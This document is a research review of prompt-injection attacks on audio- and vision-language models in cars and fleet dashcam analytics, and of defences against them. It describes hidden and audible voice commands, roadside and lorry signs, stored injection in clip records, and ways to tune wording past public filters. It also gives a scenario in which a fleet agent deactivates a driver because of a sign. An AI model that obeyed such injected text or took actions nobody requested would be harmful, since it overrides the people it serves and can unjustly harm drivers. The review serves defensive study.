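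The compliance figures may understate the risk for a cabin assistant. Grok-4's safety training could make it refuse a harmful request, but a cabin assistant has no such reason to refuse to open a window. Transcription accuracy is a better guide to the risk, and the recogniser got only 2 to 4% of the words wrong in the noise tests. The method also worked on two audio-language models that skip transcription, with compliance rates of 98% for GLM-4-Voice and 58% for Qwen-Omni-Turbo.

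Unlike AudioHijack, the study included a listening test. Thirty-two people sat about a metre from a loudspeaker and tried to tell background sound with a hidden command from the same sound without one. They were right 47.5 to 52.5% of the time, which is no better than guessing. But the listeners were aged 21 to 63, and children can often hear higher frequencies than adults, so a child in the car might notice a difference.

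### Audible commands

An audible command needs no special signal and survives playback as well as any other speech, but whether it works depends on the model. Hou, He and colleagues (2025) tested five models in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection*. They gave each model a typed question about a recording that also contained a different, spoken question. They inserted the speech into the audio files rather than playing it through the air. The table shows how often each model kept to the user's question, with and without a warning in its prompt.

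| Model | No warning (% resisted) | With warning (% resisted) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-audio | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 10 | 32 |
| Salmonn-7B | 48 | 75 |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 92 | 98 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 94 | 96 |

The warning helped Qwen2-Audio and Salmonn considerably but did almost nothing for GPT-4o-audio, which needed it most. Models that were better at following instructions tended to be easier to divert, though five models are too few to show a general pattern. Faster speech usually weakened the attack. Louder speech strengthened it in some tests, so a command played at the volume of a car's sound system might work better than a quiet one from a phone.

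As with images, a model can resist instructions that people would notice and still follow hidden ones. Phi-4-Multimodal ignored 94% of the spoken questions, yet AudioHijack made the same model misuse tools in 78 to 92% of trials. Audible attacks may also be harder to resist in a car than in the test by Hou and colleagues, who typed the user's question. In a car, the driver's request and a hostile command would both arrive as speech.

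### Tests in vehicles

Hidden perturbations can work despite road noise. In *AdvPulse*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested perturbations lasting less than a second, which an attacker can play without timing them to the user's speech. The perturbations succeeded 76.0% of the time on average inside vehicles, even with loud engine and road noise, and more than 89.6% of the time indoors. The targets were older audio recognition systems that chose from fixed categories, so the test doesn't show that a longer instruction to an audio-language model would survive the same noise. There seems to be no public test of that in a moving car.

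The best evidence from a moving car comes from tests of a defence called SIEVE. Wang and colleagues installed two microphones in a Toyota Camry and tested SIEVE with the engine idling, on local streets and on a highway. SIEVE first checks whether a voice comes from several loudspeakers at once. It then looks for signs of a single loudspeaker, such as weak low frequencies, and finally uses the voice's direction to decide whether the driver is speaking.

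| Driving condition | Detects several loudspeakers (% correct) | Separates human from loudspeaker (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Idling | 83.3 | 97.5 |
| About 20 mph | 73.8 | 96.8 |
| About 50 mph | 71.4 | 94.2 |

The second check remained reliable at speed, but the first was much less reliable. On the highway, it correctly identified a single loudspeaker as one source in only 58.3% of tests. A driver's voice is also a single source, so this check could wrongly reject real commands.

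### What each defence leaves open

Sound from the side reaches one of SIEVE's microphones slightly before the other. The delay is

Δt = d cos α / v

where d is the distance between the microphones, α is the angle between the sound's direction and the line through them, and v is the speed of sound. SIEVE's microphones are 5 cm apart and face the driver, so the driver's voice reaches both at almost the same time. A voice from the side can arrive up to about 0.15 milliseconds earlier at one of them.

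SIEVE's direction check identified the driver correctly in 96.8% of tests. The passenger directly behind the driver was the hardest to rule out, so Wang and colleagues added a comparison with the driver's earlier wake-up commands. The direction check should stop most audible commands from passengers and from speakers elsewhere in the car, but it does not rule out commands played from a phone in the driver's lap or on a mount in front of them. The researchers tested SIEVE with replayed speech, including speech altered to sound less like a loudspeaker, but not with near-ultrasonic commands or hidden perturbations.

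Speaker verification checks whether a voice matches the driver's. It should reject an announcer or a stranger at the window. But Wang and colleagues warn that a passenger can imitate the driver and that noise makes the check unreliable. A recording or a synthetic copy of the driver's voice might also pass.

An attack that plays while the driver is speaking is a more basic problem for both checks. *PhantomSound* (2023) describes a perturbation that changes how a speech recogniser transcribes the user's own command. The attack can pass a check for a live speaker because a real person is talking at the same time. The attacker needs access to the recogniser's transcripts but not its parameters, and can play the perturbation repeatedly until the user speaks the right command. A microphone array that suppresses sound from other directions might still weaken the attack, but one that only checks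 where the loudest voice comes from probably would not.

Filtering out high frequencies can block near-ultrasonic commands only if it happens before the microphone turns them into ordinary speech frequencies. Software receives the signal after that point, so filtering there is too late. When Ling and colleagues recorded their signals, the iPhone and a commercial microphone removed the near-ultrasonic frequencies automatically, and the attack still worked on both. This filtering also helped the attacker, because one type of detector needs those frequencies to compare with the recovered speech. A filter on the car's own loudspeakers would work better, since it would stop the signal before it reached the microphone, but it would not block sound from a passenger's phone, an audible command or a perturbation at ordinary frequencies.

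Processing the sound can also disrupt hidden perturbations. Sadasivan and colleagues completely stopped their own over-the-air attack by changing the recording's sampling rate by 20%, or by compressing and rebuilding the recording with EnCodec, an AI-based audio codec. Noise reduction worked at full strength but failed at 75%. An instruction to ignore background noise had no effect. The researchers expect that an attacker who knew about the processing could design around it, as they had done with room distortions, but they did not test this.

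The car also has access to the audio signal sent to its speakers. Hands-free systems already use this signal to remove echoes from phone calls, and the same technique could remove much of the radio or a caller's voice before the sound reaches the assistant. Ordinary echo removal would probably miss a near-ultrasonic command, because the speech is not in the signal sent to the speakers and appears only in the microphone.

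With push-to-talk, the assistant listens only after the driver presses a button. This prevents the radio from waking it and shortens the time in which a hidden sound can work. Hands-free activation is more convenient but lacks this protection. Even with push-to-talk, an attacker can still play a hidden sound while the assistant is listening, such as the repeated perturbations in *PhantomSound*.

It also can't help when the driver deliberately asks the assistant to open a hostile recording. The driver's voice is genuine and comes from the right seat, and the button press is intentional. Checks on the live speaker would all pass because the hidden instruction is in the file.

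## What could injected content do in fleet analytics?

Injected content could hide a driver's mistake, put a false statement on someone's record or make an AI agent take an action that no manager asked for. No published research seems to have shown any of this on a fleet product, though an incident could have gone unreported. These risks are inferred from how fleet products work and from attacks on other systems that store and search images.

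### How a clip becomes a decision

In fleet systems, the camera usually saves a short clip when something triggers it, such as hard braking or signs that the driver is tired. Software then describes the clip, indexes it for search and uses it in the driver's score or an incident report. In the newest products, an AI agent may also message the driver or start paperwork.

The trigger rarely needs a language model. *When AI brings your loved one home safe* (Barragán, 2026) compares the hardware in cameras from Samsara, a US supplier of fleet technology, to a smartwatch. A small network that detects only a fixed list of things, such as phones or yawns, can't follow injected instructions, for the same reason that a conventional sign detector can't. A product sold as an "AI dash cam" may therefore not contain a VLM.

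The clearest use of a VLM is in reviewing alerts after the camera raises them. In April, LightMetrics (2026) launched a cloud service that re-examines every camera alert before a manager sees it, and credits advances in vision-language models for it. In early customer deployments, the share of drowsiness alerts that were correct rose from 94% to 99.1%. But the model could also remove real alerts if something in the clip misleads it.

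According to *Smarter safety starts here* (Gibson, 2025), Samsara's software writes summaries of events from footage and trip data. The summaries cover what happened, why, and who may need coaching (Gibson, 2025, *The new standard in fleet safety*). This suggests a language model, but neither article specifies the type of model or whether it processes the video. If a text model receives only labels from other software, such as "hard braking" and "snow", the words on a passing sign never reach it.

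Netradyne's Video LiveSearch handles the search step. Netradyne (2026) says the in-vehicle camera indexes virtually all road-facing driving time, but does not name a VLM. A search tool can work by comparing vectors for a manager's query with vectors for each clip, much as CLIP matches captions to images. Such a tool would not follow an injected instruction, though words in a scene could still change a clip's ranking.

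LiveSearch screens the queries managers type and rejects unapproved uses, such as tracking number plates. The screening covers only those queries, so it doesn't protect against text in road footage.

Other products assess drivers or start insurance claims. *Samsara's new safety innovations help fleets see, understand, and act on risk* (Alexander, 2026) describes AI "ride-alongs" that assess drivers on 22 factors. The feature also assigns training, according to *Samsara introduces new AI capabilities* in the trucking magazine CCJ. Within minutes of a crash, Nexar sends the insurer a first notice of loss, the report that starts a claim. Nexar's first check uses motion-sensor data, which a sign can't fake.

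Waylens, another camera company, is adding software that confirms crashes from the footage itself and generates the same kind of notice. Fleet Auto News' *Fleet dashcams move from recording crashes to predicting risk* puts the number of cameras at more than 150,000. The software uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models but also behind many vision systems that handle no language.

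The agents do use language models. Motive, a rival of Samsara, lets customers connect their fleet data to tools such as Claude and ChatGPT, which can message drivers, create dispatches and change camera settings. Motive's own assistant can deactivate a driver during a conversation, according to the company's *AI assistant Atlas*. Samsara lets customers build agents that communicate with drivers and handle paperwork. Its software can also draft claims, but those described in Alexander's *Announcing new innovations to reduce risk, increase efficiency, and digitally transform operations* (2026) are warranty claims for repairs, not crash claims.

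| Step | Product | Does the company say it uses a language model? |
|---|---|---|
| Re-check an alert | LightMetrics' cloud service | Yes, it credits VLMs |
| Summarise an event | Samsara's AI Insights | Not named, but likely |
| Search video | Netradyne's Video LiveSearch | Not named |
| Report a crash | Waylens with InsureVision | Names a transformer, not a VLM |
| Take an action | Motive's connector | Yes, the customer chooses one |

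It is less clear whether the agents read anything that came from a camera. Motive's list of supported data includes safety events, scorecards and messages, but not clips or their descriptions. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan reports in *Samsara Beyond 2026* that Samsara's custom agents reason over video as well as dispatch and maintenance data. Anthropic's *MyGeotab MCP* lists tools called SearchMedia, Set and Remove in a connector for Geotab, another fleet platform. The names suggest that one agent could both search media and change records, but it is unclear from them what text a search returns.

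Messages may therefore be an easier route into Motive's connector than video. A driver can put text in front of the agent by writing to the office, which would be ordinary indirect injection and would not involve a camera.

### What research systems do with dashcam clips

Published research systems give a better view of how one model's description reaches another. Yokoi, Sasaki and Yamaguchi (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Incident Reports from Dashcam Videos*, built one at the self-driving company Turing. A VLM first writes a caption for one frame in every ten. A text-only model then reads the captions and picks the frame i in which the incident happens. Finally, a VLM looks at the frames around i and writes the report. It receives the set

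F = { i + mk : −t ≤ m ≤ t }

where m takes whole-number values, k is the gap between the frames it samples and t sets how many it takes on each side.

The model that chooses frame i never sees the video, but if a caption repeated hostile words from a sign, those words would be in the model's prompt. With the widest settings in the paper, k = 12 and t = 10, the report covers 120 frames (four seconds) on each side of i. An injection that moved i by more than four seconds could leave the crash out of the report, and a report about an uneventful stretch of road would look normal. The researchers did not test this.

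Yokoi and colleagues' system came second of 29 teams in a public competition, scoring 0.1498 against the winner's 0.1518. The score averages three measures of how closely a report matches a reference text, so it isn't the share of reports that were correct. They also found that the system sometimes confused left and right, which could matter a great deal in a dispute over a crash.

Bhat, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-AutoDrive*, trained VLMs at NVIDIA to sort short clips into normal driving, near-collisions and collisions. Training raised their main model's accuracy on 198 test clips from 35.35% to 77.27%, but the model still missed 30 of the 66 collisions. To make some of the training examples, they put captions from a VLM into the prompt of a separate reasoning model. Words on a roadside sign could in principle enter the captions, then the prompt, and end up in the training data.

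*AUTOPILOT VQA* tests such models with questions about more than 600 dashcam clips, including who was at fault. The best team averaged 65.8%, and many entries scored about 39 to 40% (Damodharan, Alshami and colleagues, 2026). Because every answer comes from a fixed set of categories, an injected sentence could change who gets the blame but couldn't add a new accusation.

With error rates like these, a manager who found one wrong report would have little reason to suspect an attack. *Toward Automatic Safe Driving Instruction* (Sakajo, Takato and colleagues, 2025) describes one such error, in a report on a clip of a driver who rolled through a junction on an icy road. The fine-tuned model reported that the driver had used "aggressive language", although the correct description mentioned none and the model does not process sound.

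An untuned version of the same model described a vehicle near a building labelled "Body Shop". This shows that a VLM can copy roadside text into a clip description even when nobody is attacking the system. The fine-tuned version did not mention the sign. Training a model to describe only driving events may therefore keep some stray text out of the record, though a single clip is weak evidence.

### Content that acts later

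A hostile sign usually stops affecting a driving model once the car has passed it, but in fleet software its words can remain in a description or an index until someone's question retrieves them. This is stored injection, meaning hostile content that a system saves and a model reads later. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) covers the same problem in systems that look up stored documents before they answer, where planted content can persist across many queries and sessions.

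The attacker needs the search to find the planted item and the model to use it. *Vis-Poison* (2026), which plants a single image for each question in an image store, writes the two conditions as

R(q, D) = {I_p} and M(q, {I_p}) ~ a_adv

where R is the search, q is the question, D is the store with the planted image I_p in it, M is the model and a_adv is the wrong answer the attacker wants. If a planted clip came up in a quarter of the relevant searches and the model repeated its false content half the time, the attack would work on one search in eight.

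How often a search finds planted material depends on how well the attacker can guess the question. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) reports that, in tests on stores that continuously take in new content, searches returned planted items for 75 to 100% of the queries the attacker had designed them for, 12 to 38% of other queries on the same topic, and none of 40 unrelated queries. The 12 to 38% range is rough because each test had only eight such queries, of which one to three returned planted items.

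Fleet managers' questions are fairly predictable, which would help an attacker. In CCJ's *Netradyne video search tool expands use cases for dash cams* (2026), Netradyne's product chief gave examples such as searches for vehicles that met a locked gate and workers without hard hats. But a road sign is much harder to tailor to a query than a planted document, because the attacker can't adjust it digitally.

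Agents that keep a memory create a similar risk. In an example from *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (2026), the attacker alters the stored caption of a user's dog photograph so that the agent later names the wrong breed. *MemVenom* (2026) uses planted images to change what a web agent does after it recalls them. The attack also had some success with image-search models it was not designed for, so keeping the choice of search model secret may not be enough.

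Video has had less attention. *Adversarial Video Promotion Against Text-to-Video Retrieval* (2025) makes altered videos rank higher in text searches, and *Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling in Video Large Language Models* (2025) attacks the step that selects frames for a video model. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) adds text to the frames or speech to the soundtrack. These attacks require editing the video before the model receives it, which a claimant submitting their own dashcam clip could do but a passing motorist couldn't.

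Attacks through the camera remain less studied. Li and colleagues, who worked on AI glasses, note that most research on injection into VLMs uses digital images. The main evidence that a fleet VLM might follow words it sees on the road therefore comes from experiments that tested small vehicles with physical signs.

### One sign in many vehicles' records

A sign beside a busy road can enter the records of every vehicle that passes it. How often this happens depends mostly on whether the cameras index all driving or save only clips around events.

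Suppose 500 vans each pass a sign twice in an eight-hour day, and each time the sign is readable for five seconds. A system that indexes everything would record it 1,000 times a day. Now suppose each van instead saves one ten-second clip a day, at a random moment. The clip overlaps with the sign if it starts within a window of about 15 seconds on either pass, so the expected number of clips is

500 × (2 × 15) / 28,800 ≈ 0.5

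or about one every two days. Saving less footage therefore gives some protection against roadside signs. It gives much less against text on a vehicle, because a driver who brakes sharply can cause the vehicle behind to brake too, and the saved clip would then show the back of the vehicle in front.

Making text legible is also easier for an attacker in fleet analytics than in driving, because one clear frame may be enough to put the words into a description. Turing's system would write about 30 captions for ten seconds of video, which gives it many chances to read a sign.

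Some fleet cameras are designed to capture text. According to Work Truck's *Motive Focuses on Integration & Automation* (2026), Motive's latest camera has a zoom lens that captures number plates on the move, and it also reads speed limit signs. These functions may run on specialised software that can't follow instructions. But a VLM that later processed the same footage might be able to read lettering not much larger than a number plate's.

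A large fleet helps the attacker and also makes a false record harder to catch in time. A manager can't watch everything, and even a detector with a low false-alarm rate would produce many false alarms across the fleet.

### From a lorry to an agent's task

Suppose a van is following a lorry with a written request on its rear doors to take the driver behind off duty. The lorry slows, the van brakes hard and its camera uploads a clip. The fleet uses one model to describe clips, another to write a weekly summary and an agent to handle any outstanding items in the summary.

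| Stage | What the system holds | What the lorry's words have become |
|---|---|---|
| Clip | Video of the lorry's doors | Part of the scene |
| Description | A note that a sign on the lorry asked for the driver to be taken off duty | A quotation with a source |
| Weekly summary | One hard-braking event and a request to take the driver off duty | A request with no source |
| Agent's task | A change to the driver's account | An instruction |

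The agent treats data as an instruction when it deactivates the account because of the words on the sign. The summarising model makes this likely earlier by mistakenly leaving out that the request came from a lorry. Neither of the other two models obeys the sign. One describes it accurately and the other shortens a long text, so testing either model alone might reveal nothing wrong.

The model that describes the clip could also follow the injected sentence instead of quoting it. It might then write that the driver should be taken off duty, which would look like the system's own conclusion to everyone downstream. A filter between the description and the summary would have no suspicious quotation to find.

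A false observation could also make the driver lose a shift. If the text only made the first model report that the driver was asleep, the agent would be applying the company's policy to a false report.

Parts of this chain exist. The untuned model in the study by Sakajo and colleagues copied a sign into a description, Samsara offers an AI-written weekly recap, and Motive's assistant can deactivate a driver. However, these are separate systems, and Samsara writes its recap for the driver, not for an agent. Nobody has publicly shown text from a road passing through all the steps. A fleet that requires a manager to approve actions such as deactivating a driver could still stop it at the last step.

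### Who would gain

Drivers probably have the best opportunity to inject content, because they control what the cabin camera sees. They can try something different each week and notice whether a manager mentions it. A driver who often looks at a phone might want the software to dismiss the alert, or to label a harsh stop as defensive driving, which Samsara's software flags for praise. Text in the cabin would look bad if a manager watched the clip, but if the attack worked, no alert would prompt the manager to watch it. Covering the camera is simpler but more obvious.

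A party to a crash has more money at stake but less opportunity to inject content. Most people don't know they are about to crash, so preparing a sign makes sense mainly for someone who plans to stage one. The sign would also appear in the video, probably close to the attacker's number plate. Fraudsters have easier methods. *Accidents that never happened* (Gaweda, van Es and colleagues, 2025) reports that criminals already use AI to make crash photographs and police reports. Injection might appeal more to a claimant who can edit a clip before submitting it.

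Researchers are already testing how well models divide the blame for a crash, the judgement such a claimant would want to influence. *Responsibility Distribution Estimation in Ego-View Accident Videos with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives models ten video frames and written notes for this task. In one example, GPT-5 blamed the wrong party and its split was off by 30 percentage points. A fine-tuned model exactly matched the reference split in 79.1% of cases, but a language model had helped produce the reference splits.

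*Interpretable Traffic Responsibility from Dashcam Video via Legal Multi Agent Reasoning* (2026) describes another system, which uses video and text to determine the type of responsibility and the relevant Chinese traffic law. A false line in a clip description could therefore affect a legal argument, and it might harm someone outside the fleet who never sees the software's output.

A thief who wants a van to be hard to find in the footage could put a false company name on its side. This could mislead the system's description of the van without injecting any instruction, and it would fool people too. A more ambitious thief could try to get an agent to reveal where a load is or to redirect it. Motive's connector can locate vehicles and create dispatches, and anyone who connects it sees data for the whole fleet, whatever their role in the company. Only fleet administrators can connect it for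 now, so there are fewer agents, but each has broad access. The thief would still need a way to get text from the road to the agent, and phoning the dispatcher might work better.

A competitor could try to damage a rival's safety scores or fill its search results with useless clips. A sign near the rival's depot would reach many of its vehicles, but also any others that passed, and the competitor would have little control over which drivers it affected. This motive seems the weakest of the four.

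The original footage is the best remedy for anyone with a false record, if the fleet keeps it. With Video LiveSearch, managers download only the clips they need. If a misleading sign pushed the right clip too far down the search results, a manager might not download it before newer video overwrote it.

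## Can injected text be filtered out or detected before it does harm?

Filters that find and hide suspicious text stop most readable injections in laboratory tests. In one study of 12 models, one such filter cut the average attack success rate from about 27% to 3%. But the attackers in these tests rarely tried to get past the defence, and a vehicle needs to read some of the text that a filter might hide.

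### Three places to intervene

A defence can act on the image before it reaches the model, on the features the model computes from the image, or on the model's answer. An image filter works with any model, including one a carmaker rents from another company, but it has to select what to hide with no information about how the model would respond. An internal defence can measure how the text affects the model, much as the attention-based detector does for audio, but it needs access to the model's parameters. An output check examines the model's decision, so a command to drive at pedestrians is fairly easy to catch, but a plausible wrong answer, such as the wrong direction at a junction, is much harder.

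### Hiding text in pictures from smart glasses

Li and colleagues tested both an image filter and an internal defence in their study of AI glasses. They first attacked 12 VLMs without any defence, using 600 digital images and more than 200 photographs they took indoors with Meta smart glasses. Some attacks targeted decisions, for example by making the model give the wrong exit direction or describe a staircase as safe. Others targeted content, such as the description of a person. GPT-5.2 judged the answers, and a wrong direction counted as a successful attack only if the model did not attribute it to the sign.

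The researchers report success rates of up to 96% on digital images and 60% on photographs. The 60% must be some kind of average, because several combinations of model and task reached 100% on photographs. The table shows the photograph results for the two tasks closest to driving.

| Model | Wrong direction, no filter (%) | Wrong direction, filter (%) | Hazard called safe, no filter (%) | Hazard called safe, filter (%) |
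|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 100 | 12 | 100 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 77 | 8 | 100 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23 | 0 | 88 | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 31 | 4 | 69 | 12 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 35 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 62 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 23 |

The Qwen and Gemini families were the most vulnerable overall. Averaged over all six tasks, the attacks succeeded 67% of the time on Qwen3-VL-235B and 52% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 28% on GPT-4o, 15% on Claude Sonnet 4 and 7% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Larger models also tended to be more vulnerable. In the Qwen2.5 family, the average rose from 7% at 7 billion parameters to 38% at 72 billion. But a model's average is a poor guide to its results on any one task. GPT-4o never gave the wrong direction but often called a hazard safe, while Gemini 3 Flash did the opposite.

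The image filter, TaCo-Guard, first uses OCR to find text in the picture. A small language model then scores each piece of text from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be a hostile instruction. The filter blurs only text that scores above 0.7, so harmless text should stay readable, and then passes the picture to the VLM.

The filter reduced nearly every attack success rate that was above zero. The weakest results were for Claude Sonnet 4, which still called a hazard safe in 23% of trials, and for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where the success rate of attacks that distorted the description of an event fell only from 19% to 15%. Because the filter works the same way whichever VLM comes after it, some hostile text probably got through and swayed some models more than others.

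Almost all of these rates are multiples of 1/26, which suggests each is based on 26 photographs. With a sample that small, even a measured rate of zero is compatible with a true success rate of about 11%. Li and colleagues say the effect on the models' ordinary performance is limited, but give no figures for lost accuracy or added delay. The filter has to run an OCR program and a second language model before the VLM can start, so the delay could be significant.

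Covering the text with a blank patch may work better than blurring it. *QuISE* (2026) compared ways of altering attack text in 600 pictures and found that changing or removing its meaning, which includes deleting or covering the words, worked better than changing its appearance, which includes blurring, rotating or fading them. A blank patch would be no harder to apply than a blur.

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, tested a defence that covers all text with a solid colour. Their models had to plan how a robot arm should sort fruit and vegetables, with a printed note on the table giving a different instruction. Without a defence, the notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. With the text covered, they succeeded in none of 5,400 trials. The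 notes were easy to find because they were always in the same place under an overhead camera. The researchers warn that masking could harm tasks that depend on labels, such as identifying medicines.

### Working on the model's internal features

The internal defence that Li and colleagues tested compares the picture with a copy in which TaCo-Guard has blurred the suspicious text. It finds the image vectors that differ most between the two versions and pulls them back towards the clean version, roughly as follows:

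v′ = (1 − g) v + g v_clean

where v is the original vector, v_clean is the matching vector from the blurred copy, and g sets how far to pull it back. This should preserve more of the picture than blurring does.

The researchers tested this extra step on two models and one task, giving exit directions. The attack success rate fell from 35% to 8% on Llama 3.2 11B and from 4% to 0% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. TaCo-Guard alone achieved the same rates on that task, so the extra step brought no measurable gain in security. It also depends on TaCo-Guard to produce the clean copy, so if the OCR program misses a sign, the two versions look the same and both defences fail.

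Other internal defences don't need a clean copy. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that weakening the word-reading parts of a vision encoder, without retraining it, made several VLMs more accurate on questions about images with misleading text. *Dyslexify* (2025) makes a similar change to CLIP and compares it with finding and blurring the text. Blurring gave better protection for every size of model, but it has to run on every image, whereas the internal change is made once and adds no delay.

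Internal features could also help a system detect attacks. Balakrishnan and colleagues measured the distance between the vector for an image of some text and the vector for the text itself. Attacks worked more often when this distance was smaller, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.93 across four models. A detector could use the distance to estimate whether a model is likely to read text clearly enough to follow it. It could not use the distance to tell whether the text is hostile, because a clear road sign would also have a small distance.

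### What changes between glasses and a vehicle

The glasses study gives good evidence that VLMs follow printed text in real places and that hiding the text helps. The filter's success rates are less likely to carry over to driving, mainly because TaCo-Guard looks for text that resembles an instruction. That makes sense indoors, where few objects carry instructions, but many legitimate road signs are instructions. Li and colleagues did not test road signs, and a filter tuned for glasses might blur "road closed" along with an attacker's sign.

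The attack's success rate also fell with distance. When the researchers photographed the text from 1 to 2.5 metres away, it dropped from 67% to 29% on Qwen3-VL-235B and from 26% to 0% on GPT-4o over that range. Road signs are larger but much further away, so the OCR program could miss words that the VLM can still read. The same could happen with languages that the OCR program isn't set up to read. The researchers used some signs in Chinese and German but didn't report the filter's results on them separately.

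Someone wearing smart glasses can usually wait a second or two for an answer and check it against what they see, although a blind wearer may not be able to check it this way. A driving system has less time and may act before anyone can check. Fleet analytics is closer to smart glasses because it can hold a clip while a filter runs. Its software also has less need than a driving system to act on the signs in a video.

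### NutVLM, a defence for driving models

Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *NutVLM*, built a defence specifically for driving VLMs. It first sorts images into three groups: clean images, images with a patch, and images with a perturbation spread across the whole picture. To do this, it tries to reconstruct each block of the image from what it has learned about normal images, then measures the errors. Large errors suggest tampering, and their distribution helps to show which type:

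C = L × (1 − H)^0.8

where L is the share of the total error in the largest connected region, and H runs from 0 if all the error is in one block to 1 if it is spread evenly. Suppose a patch accounts for 60% of the error and H is 0.4. C is then about 0.40. If the largest region has only 5% of the error and H is 0.95, C is about 0.005. NutVLM treats an attacked image as patched if C is above 0.02, and otherwise as perturbed.

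NutVLM's correction depends on the type of attack. For a patch, it covers the area in grey. For a perturbation, it uses CLIP to check how well the image matches the question. If they match poorly, it adds to the prompt a short string of word fragments calculated to direct the model's attention back to the scene.

The researchers tested NutVLM only on patches and perturbations, not on readable instructions. The attacks included CADA, which targets driving VLMs, and six more general methods. Street scenes normally contain printed words, so a detector that looks for unusual pixels would probably miss a hostile sign. If the detector did flag the sign, the grey mask would hide it, but the mask might also hide genuine signs.

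The defence produced only small gains, even on the attacks it was built for. The table shows scores for Dolphins, where higher is better. The two tests use different scoring methods.

| Condition | No defence | NutVLM |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-image test, clean images | 45.03 | 46.83 |
| Whole-image test, strongest attack | 40.86 | 41.74 |
| Patch test, clean images | 55.57 | 56.07 |
| Patch test, strongest attack | 50.86 | 53.64 |

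In the whole-image test, NutVLM raised scores by an average of 1.06 points but did not make the model less sensitive to the attack. The strongest attack lowered the undefended score by 4.2 points and the defended score by 5.1. Under that attack, NutVLM also lowered the score for questions about traffic lights from 59.03 to 54.77. The patch results are better, with an average gain of 3.83 points. The paper's headline improvement of 4.89% appears to be the sum of these two averages, so neither test showed an improvement that large.

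The detector classified 71.89% of driving images correctly, and its F1 score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, was 73.94%. The correction step slowed the system only slightly, from 0.46 to 0.44 frames per second, but each frame still takes more than two seconds to process. A car at 50 km/h travels over 30 metres in that time.

### Compression, smoothing and transcripts

Simpler processing can remove computed perturbations. Chang and colleagues found that JPEG compression cut the success rate of their computed pixel attack from 94% to 4%. An attack designed to survive compression still worked only 8% of the time. Compression also blocked helpful messages hidden in the pixels, but this would not matter on a road, because legitimate signs are not hidden that way.

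Patches are harder to remove than perturbations spread across an image because they can be large and obvious. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors* (2024), an early study of the problem, focuses on patches that make a VLM write the attacker's text, since earlier methods could already clean up the spread-out kind. Its defence is called SmoothVLM. Smoothing generally means running a model on several randomly altered copies of an image and taking the most common answer. This can disrupt a computed pattern that has to be exact, but it probably won't stop a model from reading a sign in large letters.

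In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) tested several defences on newer models. The attacks used readable text in images of documents, meant to make the model use a tool without permission.

| Defence | GPT-5.5 (% success) | Claude Opus 4.7 (%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 47 | 85 |
| JPEG compression | 21 | 24 | 65 |
| Shrinking and re-enlarging the image | 4 | 25 | 57 |
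| Adding a transcript with injections removed | 38 | 19 | 46 |
| Adding a full transcript marked as untrusted | 21 | 6 | 5 |

None of these defences worked well on all three models. Shrinking the image almost stopped the attack on GPT-5.5, but it would also make distant road signs harder to read. Removing the injection from the transcript helped only a little, probably because the model still received the original image containing it. A filter has to change the input the VLM receives, because supplying a clean version alongside the original is not enough.

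### Checking the answer

Samarakoon and colleagues also tested an output check. After the model planned the robot's actions, they sent the image, the original command and the plan back to the same model in a separate call and asked it to correct any plan that did not follow the command. This lowered the attack success rate from 27.0% to 4.1% for GPT-4o, from 29.4% to 2.9% for Gemini and from 5.0% to zero for Qwen.

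The checker also receives the image containing the hostile note, so the note can mislead it too. On Gemini, the attacks that still succeeded were mostly notes that sounded like safety notices. A checker without the image would avoid this problem, but it couldn't check whether a driving decision suited the road.

The model's explanation could also help reveal an attack. In this experiment, the explanation mentioned the note in 99.9% of the successful attacks, so a system that flagged any plan citing text in the scene would have caught almost all of them. It would also have raised many unnecessary alarms, since Gemini followed the note in only 56% of the cases where it mentioned it. This check would be even less reliable on a road, where a good explanation often cites a sign.

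### Attackers who know about the defence

Most of these results come from attacks that were not designed to beat the defence, so they show only the minimum an attacker could achieve. Chen and colleagues optimised their images only against undefended models. Li and colleagues call their defences prototypes that need testing on more varied attacks, and Samarakoon and colleagues leave optimised attacks to future work.

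A detector can become much less effective when attackers adapt to it. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) tested a detector for harmful requests against attackers who altered their inputs to lower its confidence. With Qwen3-VL-4B, the success rate of image attacks rose from 32% to 59% as the attackers made larger changes. A strengthened detector reduced it only to 51%. These attacks were jailbreaks rather than text injections, and an attacker using a roadside sign usually has fewer chances to experiment, unless the defence uses public software that they can test at home.

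TaCo-Guard uses the public OCR program EasyOCR and the public language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. An attacker could therefore try different wordings until one scored below 0.7, then check whether it still worked on a similar VLM. Wording that resembles an ordinary road sign might pass both tests. Other detectors that rely on a language model's judgement, such as *MPIDetector* (2026), could have a similar weakness because they also have to process the attacker's words.

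### Signs that a vehicle needs to read

Burbano and colleagues argue that disabling a model's ability to read removes much of the reason for putting a VLM in a vehicle, which is to handle situations its designers did not plan for. This objection would apply even to a filter that no attacker could evade. They give the example of flaggers, who direct traffic around roadworks. Self-driving cars already struggle with flaggers' signs, and a filter that hid the signs would make this worse.

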